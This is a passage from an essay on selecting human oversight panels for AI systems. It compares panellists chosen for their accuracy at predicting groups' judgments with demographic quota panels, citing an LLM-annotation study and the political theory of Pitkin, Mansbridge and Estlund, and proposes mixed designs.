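A developer can also combine a model with human raters. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) have a model rate every comment and people rate a small sample, then use the sample to correct the model's average. For example, if the model's average rating is 2.0 and people over 50 rate the sampled comments 0.4 points lower than the model does, the corrected average for that group is 1.6.

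Their method also learns which groups the model predicts worst and spends more of the budget on raters from those groups. It gives each of these extra ratings less weight so they don't distort the result. The researchers tested it with GPT-5.2 on POPQUORN's ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | People aged 50 and over | Average of three age groups |
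|---|---|---|
| Model alone, best version | Over 24 | 14.2 |
| Model corrected by randomly chosen ratings | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Model corrected by extra ratings from groups it predicts worst | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Adding people made a large difference. Choosing which people to add made the estimate for older raters slightly better but the average worse, because collecting more ratings from older people left fewer for everyone else. On a politeness task, the error for older people fell further, from 13.6 points to 11.2, and the average was again slightly worse. A developer would have to decide whether accuracy for the worst-predicted group matters more than overall accuracy.

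The human raters in this arrangement gave their own judgments rather than predicting anyone else's. The results therefore show a need for members of each group, not for outsiders who predict the group well. This weakens the case for the proposal, because a developer could have a model predict a group's judgments cheaply and pay members of the group to correct the predictions.

A human predictor would still belong on the panel if they were more accurate than the model about a particular group, or if their mistakes differed enough from the model's that averaging the two predictions helped. The best evidence that some people could do this comes from Amin and colleagues' study, in which they beat most models at spotting the comments that certain groups would judge differently. A trial of the proposal should therefore compare the selected panel with a model alone, with a model and the panel together,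 and with a model that group members correct, all at the same cost.

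## Political theory on whether predicting a group's judgment represents it

Suppose a developer ran a full trial and the accuracy-selected panel won, predicting each group's judgments better than a quota panel, a language model or the latest poll. The argument for replacing quota panels would then be short:

1. An oversight panel's job is to reflect what each group judges.
2. Prediction accuracy measures how well a panel does that job.
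3. So the developer should seat the people who predict most accurately, whatever group they belong to.

Political theorists have long debated similar claims about legislatures. Their work gives reasons to doubt both premises and to doubt that the conclusion follows from them.

### Reflecting a group and acting for it

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* lists four. Descriptive representatives resemble the people they represent, and substantive representatives act on those people's behalf. Symbolic representatives have meaning for the people they represent, as a monarch may for a nation. Formal representation concerns how representatives get their position and who can punish or remove them.

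A quota panel "stands for" a population because its members resemble that population. Members of a panel selected for accuracy needn't resemble the group whose judgments they predict, but their predictions match those judgments. According to the first premise, representation requires only that match.

Pitkin thought representatives also had to act for people. She defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them," a definition Uhlaner discusses in *Potentiality and Representation*. In one of Pitkin's examples, someone attends a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with figures. Jones would give up in horror and probably decide badly, so a representative who did the same would be useless to him.

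How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. If the developer wants to know how abortion opponents will react to the two-paragraph answer, an accurate prediction is enough. But if the panel sets limits on an AI agent that moves patients' money, patients' reactions may be a poor guide to their interests. A predictor might correctly report that 80% of patients have no objection, while someone acting for the patients might notice that the agent can pay the same bill twice and insist on a refund procedure first.

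Theorists describe a related choice between delegates, who follow their constituents' wishes, and trustees, who follow their own judgment of what is best. A predictor is a kind of delegate who works out what constituents want without asking them. Pitkin thought representatives should be free to use their own judgment but should have good reasons for going against their constituents' wishes. A developer could apply her view by asking panel members for a prediction and a separate recommendation, with reasons whenever the two differ. The accuracy test would show only who is good at predicting.

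### When members should speak for their own group

Mansbridge (1999) answers the question in her title, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, with "a contingent yes." Her answer depends partly on what a legislature is doing. When it adds up conflicting interests by voting, people outside a group can represent it well enough. A right-handed politician who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handers has sufficient reason to vote for their interests. This part of her argument favors using predictors for routine scoring, since a developer can give panel members a similar incentive by removing those who mispredict a group's judgments.

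When a legislature is still working out what to do, Mansbridge thinks a group's own members are most useful under two conditions. One is that the group distrusts outsiders. In the early 1970s, Senator Birch Bayh was probably the progressive senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have added a ban on sex discrimination to the US Constitution. He suggested clearer wording, but the amendment's supporters distrusted him and rejected his wording as too weak. One of his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical." Uncertainty about the amendment's meaning later contributed to its defeat. Mansbridge suspects that a female senator could have persuaded the activists to accept the new wording, or at least had a better discussion with them.

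The case shows that an outsider can be sympathetic, and possibly right, and still fail to represent people who don't trust him, though nobody can check what a female senator would have achieved. A panel of abortion-rights supporters might predict opponents' reactions perfectly, and opponents might still not believe its report. Shared identity matters more to some groups than to others. Mansbridge cites research in which Black Americans were more likely to contact a Black representative than a White one, while women were no more likely to contact a woman than a man.

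Her other condition is that the group's interests are "uncrystallized," meaning the issue is new and parties and candidates haven't taken positions on it. In 1993, Senator Jesse Helms attached an amendment to an unrelated bill. The amendment would have renewed the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, noticed it and defeated it by persuading colleagues to change their votes. Mansbridge thinks the amendment would otherwise have passed unnoticed.

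A good predictor could probably have estimated how many Black Americans would object to the Senate honoring that flag, if someone had asked. But no one except Moseley-Braun had seen that there was a question to ask. Accuracy doesn't measure that contribution, because it measures only how well people answer questions that someone has already chosen.

New AI questions often meet this second condition. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes a large gap between the AI that companies are developing and the public's understanding of it. The lab convened Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal to gather public views on AI agents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* adds that companies are already deploying agents, which in effect decides how much freedom agents should have while the debate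 continues. Few patients have a settled view about an agent that pays their medical bills, and no party has campaigned on it. Americans have argued about abortion for decades, so the case for using group members on that issue rests mostly on trust.

### Why membership isn't enough either

Mansbridge's argument relies on members reacting to new issues much as the rest of their group would. An Illinois legislator told her he knew what his rural constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment because he had grown up and worked the way they had. He may have been right, but people who guess others' views from their own often feel just as sure, and partisans misjudge even their own side.

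Members of a group also don't always see themselves as acting for it. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire had a higher percentage of women legislators than any other US state, but most of them didn't think of themselves as representing women. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) similarly distinguishes belonging to a marginalized group from having the useful understanding that people associate with belonging to it. A developer that picks overseers by demographics therefore can't be sure they have that understanding.

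Mansbridge accepts much of this. She warns against essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential nature that nobody else can understand. She recommends seating several members with different views, which has advantages that a panel with one evangelical member lacks. Several members can develop ideas together, find the confidence to state an unpopular position, show others that a concern is widely shared, and cover more of the disagreement within the group.

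Mansbridge (2023), in *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, adds that experience can influence people without their knowing it. A legislator whose relative has had cancer may favor cancer research without intending to represent such families. This is a reason to ask panel members for their own judgments as well as their predictions. If asked only for a prediction, a member who feels uneasy about a medical agent but can't say why might predict that the group will accept it, and the developer wouldn't learn about the unease.

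### What a group says now and what it would say after discussion

The second premise is that accuracy measures how well the panel does its job. Accuracy depends on which of a group's judgments the panel is meant to predict. A group can have one opinion when polled and another after its members have learned about the subject and discussed it.

Researchers measure the second kind of opinion with deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 about the proposals in Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The organizers compared the results with control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from that of other events at the time.

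Suppose 60% of a group object to the medical-payment agent in an ordinary poll. A random sample of the group then spends a weekend learning how the agent works and how patients can reverse its payments, and only 35% of the sample object afterward. One candidate had predicted 58% and another 38%. Measured against the ordinary poll, the first candidate was off by 2 points and the second by 22, but the second was much closer to the group's considered judgment. A developer that selects and scores predictors with ordinary polls will fill its panel with people like the first candidate and reward the other members for becoming more like that candidate.

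A developer could score candidates against deliberative polls instead. But each poll takes participants hours or days, so the developer might cover only a dozen items instead of 60, and scores on so few items would depend heavily on luck. The results also depend on the briefing participants receive, just as ordinary poll results can depend on the wording. A group may therefore have several possible considered judgments, and someone has to decide which briefing is fair.

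Ordinary polls are sometimes the right standard. Most people who ask a chatbot about abortion will react to its answer within seconds, so a developer that wants to avoid offending them should predict their immediate reaction. For a rule that will govern patients' money for years, informed opinion is a better guide. Even then, a developer shouldn't override a group's present objection based only on a prediction that the group would change its mind after discussion. It should hold the discussion, because otherwise it could dismiss any group's objection by claiming that the group would agree if it understood.

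Quota panels have this problem too, since their members usually give quick, uninformed judgments. A developer can brief quota members and let them change their minds, whereas predictors can only guess what the group would conclude after discussion. However, well-briefed quota members no longer resemble the rest of their group.

### Whether accuracy gives anyone authority

Predicting people's considered judgments perfectly wouldn't by itself give anyone the right to decide anything. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best has the right to be in charge. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

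Estlund grants that some people know better than others, but objects that reasonable people can doubt who those people are. If knowledge gave authority, the followers of a true religion could rule over everyone who sincerely rejected it. He therefore argues that a justification for power must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. The view that one race should dominate another, for example, doesn't count as reasonable.

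Accuracy still matters in his theory. Tossing a coin between two proposed laws would be perfectly fair, but it wouldn't give the winning law much authority. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict and reasonable people can agree that they do.

By Estlund's standard, tested predictors do better than most experts. Evangelical Christians can check a panel's predictions about evangelicals against a poll of evangelicals, whereas no poll can settle which religion is true. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* makes the related argument that people have reason to obey an expert only if they can identify and follow the expert more reliably than they could judge the issue themselves. Published test scores would make good predictors easier to identify, but people would have to trust that this accuracy carries over to new, high-stakes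 items, and they could reasonably doubt that it does.

Estlund's critics think his standard is too demanding. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best," if true, is a much more satisfying answer than "because there are more of us." He also thought that defending democracy by appealing to general acceptability was nearly circular. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents a reply by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who agrees that expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to power. He argues instead that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others.

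Brennan's argument supports using the accuracy test as a minimum requirement for people who decide on behalf of groups they don't belong to. It gives little reason to exclude quota members who only report their own reactions. A teenager who finds an answer insulting can report that accurately without knowing what anyone else thinks.

The extent of the panel's power also matters. Estlund is writing about governments, which can force people to obey. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can usually switch to another, but a patient may have no choice about the agent a hospital uses. In many designs, the panel only advises and the developer decides. Estlund's question then applies to the developer, which can't answer it by choosing different advisers.

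### Consent and accountability

Voters can authorize a politician and later remove them, but a target group can do neither with its predictors because the developer appoints them and checks their scores. Pitkin thought representation required a constant "potential readiness to respond" and institutions through which people could express their wishes, but a predictor with a good score has no need to listen to the group between polls.

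Quota members have the same weakness. Their group didn't elect them and can't remove them. They may be unlike most of its members, and if six of them sit on a panel of 200, the others can easily outvote them. Evangelicals who see an evangelical on the panel may also assume that their interests are safe and pay less attention to what the panel decides. Mansbridge quotes an interview in which a Black member of Congress said that Black voters were so loyal to their representatives that they hardly checked their performance.

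Quotas have one advantage that accurate prediction can't provide. Mansbridge's other two reasons for descriptive representation apply where a society has treated a group as unfit to govern, or where the group doubts that the government is legitimate. A panel with no Black members can suggest that Black people aren't capable of making such decisions, even if it predicts their judgments perfectly. Seeing members of the group in the role works against that idea, especially among people outside the group. But the effect on trust may be small. In her 2023 article, Mansbridge accepts the political scientist Katherine Tate's point that Black constituents feel better represented by Black legislators but don't become more trusting of the political system as a whole.

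### Who decides which groups count

Both kinds of panel require someone to list the groups. Critics of descriptive representation have asked why left-handers and redheads shouldn't have seats as well. Mansbridge replies that they should have a voice when their perspectives are relevant, for example left-handers when a committee discusses the design of surgical instruments. For longer-term representation, she suggests asking whether a group has fewer seats than chance would produce, whether its members believe they can represent themselves, and whether more powerful groups ever kept them out.

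Broad categories can also hide narrower groups whose judgments differ, as with older conservatives. Pandita and colleagues compared each group's majority verdicts on the YouTube comments with those of everyone outside the group. On a scale that corrects for chance, agreement was 0.32 for Democrats and 0.41 for women, but 0.09 for Democratic women. The 0.09 is a rough estimate because few Democratic women rated each comment, but Democratic men were also a small group and scored 0.34.

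Uhlaner suggests letting people decide which characteristics matter. One Latina voter may want a representative who shares her ethnicity, and another may care more about religion or income. Individuals can choose differently for each issue, while designers of institutions have to choose categories in advance. A developer could ask poll respondents which of their characteristics affected their answer, then add target groups based on the characteristics they mention often.

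Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2023), in *Exclusion by Design*, distinguish exclusion that persists out of habit from exclusion in bad faith, and argue that the second kind may require strong safeguards such as quotas. A developer acting in bad faith could exclude a group it expected trouble from by never polling it. Its predictors would have no score for that group and no reason to consider it, and the panel's published record would still look excellent.

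### How the prize of a seat would change behavior

Once seats depend on the score, candidates will try to raise it by any available means, and the simplest is to find out the answers. Suppose a candidate is typically off by 20 points but has seen the poll results for half the test items. Their average error falls to 10 points, and they beat an honest candidate who is off by 12. Developers can prevent this by collecting the predictions before polling the group.

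If most test items are familiar disputes, a candidate may also score well by applying a stereotype, such as "evangelicals dislike anything irreverent", without understanding why they dislike it or when they don't. In Pandita and colleagues' data, Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when judging for themselves. Many of them may have relied on the same stereotype, though shared knowledge could have the same effect. The test therefore needs items on which the stereotype gives the wrong answer.

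Stereotypes could do more damage on a panel than in a survey, because the developer would act on them. Mansbridge cites the political theorist Lisa Disch's argument that representatives partly create the groups they represent. If a chatbot treats all evangelicals as the panel imagines them, some users may come to think this is what evangelicals believe. Later polls could then make the panel look more accurate than it was at first.

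Even if every candidate were honest, a scoring rule that rewards honest predictions could also penalize an overseer for warning the group about a problem. Suppose an overseer notices that the medical agent marks risky payments in a color that some patients can't see. Only 5% of the group would object today, because hardly anyone has noticed, but 40% would object if they knew. The overseer gets the best score by predicting 5% and keeping quiet. If it predicts 5% and then warns people, and the news spreads before the poll, its prediction will be off by 35 points.

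Quota members have no accuracy score that a warning could lower, and they sometimes notice harms that outsiders miss. But they can miss things too, so a developer should also reward predictors for reporting problems. It could let overseers submit warnings separately from their predictions, and pay a bonus if many members of the group object after a pollster explains the problem to them. Someone other than the overseer should write the explanation, since a frightening description could lead members to object to a trivial fault, and the overseer would then be paid for reporting it.

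### Designs that combine prediction and membership

One compromise is the mixed design, which reserves seats for each group and uses the accuracy test to fill them. This answers the objections about distrust and about new issues that only members would notice. If the groups are equally good at predicting, it should reduce accuracy very little. Suppose the 60 candidates in the earlier example come from five groups of 12. The best ten overall would score about 1.47 standard deviations above average on the selection test, and the best two from each group would score about 1.37. With the spread of errors in that example, reserving the seats adds about half a point to the panel's error.

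The loss in accuracy is larger for groups with few candidates. The best two of four would be only about 0.66 standard deviations above average, so the developer should recruit more widely in small groups before testing anyone. It also shouldn't treat the winners as typical of their group, because the test selects people who understand others unusually well, and they may be unusual in other ways too.

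Another design uses predictors for routine items and polls the group's members when the predictions diverge or the stakes are high. This answers the objection about considered judgment if members receive information and discuss the high-stakes items before they are polled. It also weakens the objection about authority, because members make the most important judgments themselves. But predictors who share an error won't diverge, so the developer also needs to poll members on some items chosen at random. If the predictors were badly wrong on 5% of 10,000 routine items, a random check of 200 would find about ten serious errors, perhaps enough to show which topics they were getting wrong.

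A third design gives groups a right to contest predictions. The developer would publish what it expects each group to accept, and a set number of members, or an organization that speaks for them, could demand an independent poll. People could also use this right to ask to be recognized as a new target group. Of the three designs, this one comes closest to meeting Pitkin's requirement that representatives be ready to respond, and only this one lets a group hold the panel accountable on its own initiative.

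A challenge to a prediction should lead to a poll rather than a veto. Mansbridge warns that group vetoes favor the status quo, and that limiting them to disadvantaged groups raises the hard question of which groups qualify. A right to contest predictions also does little to help people who have nobody to organize a challenge. In a 1996 survey that Uhlaner describes, only about a quarter to a third of Latino respondents said that any group or organization looked out for their concerns. People also won't contest a prediction about a harm they haven't noticed, so this design needs the reserved seats or the paid warnings as well.

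The balance between members and predictors could change as a topic becomes familiar. In 1999 Mansbridge preferred flexible arrangements to permanent quotas because the need for descriptive representation depends on circumstances. A developer could start by relying on group members to judge medical-payment agents, then give predictors more of the routine work once patients have used the agents for a few years and polls give stable results. By 2023 Mansbridge had come to favor some quotas more, partly because research had found that they had the greatest effect on the political right and on relatively uncrystallized issues such as parental leave. This finding is another reason to keep the reserved seats while a topic is new. The right to contest should be permanent, because a developer that could suspend it would be most tempted to do so when a group had good reason to object.
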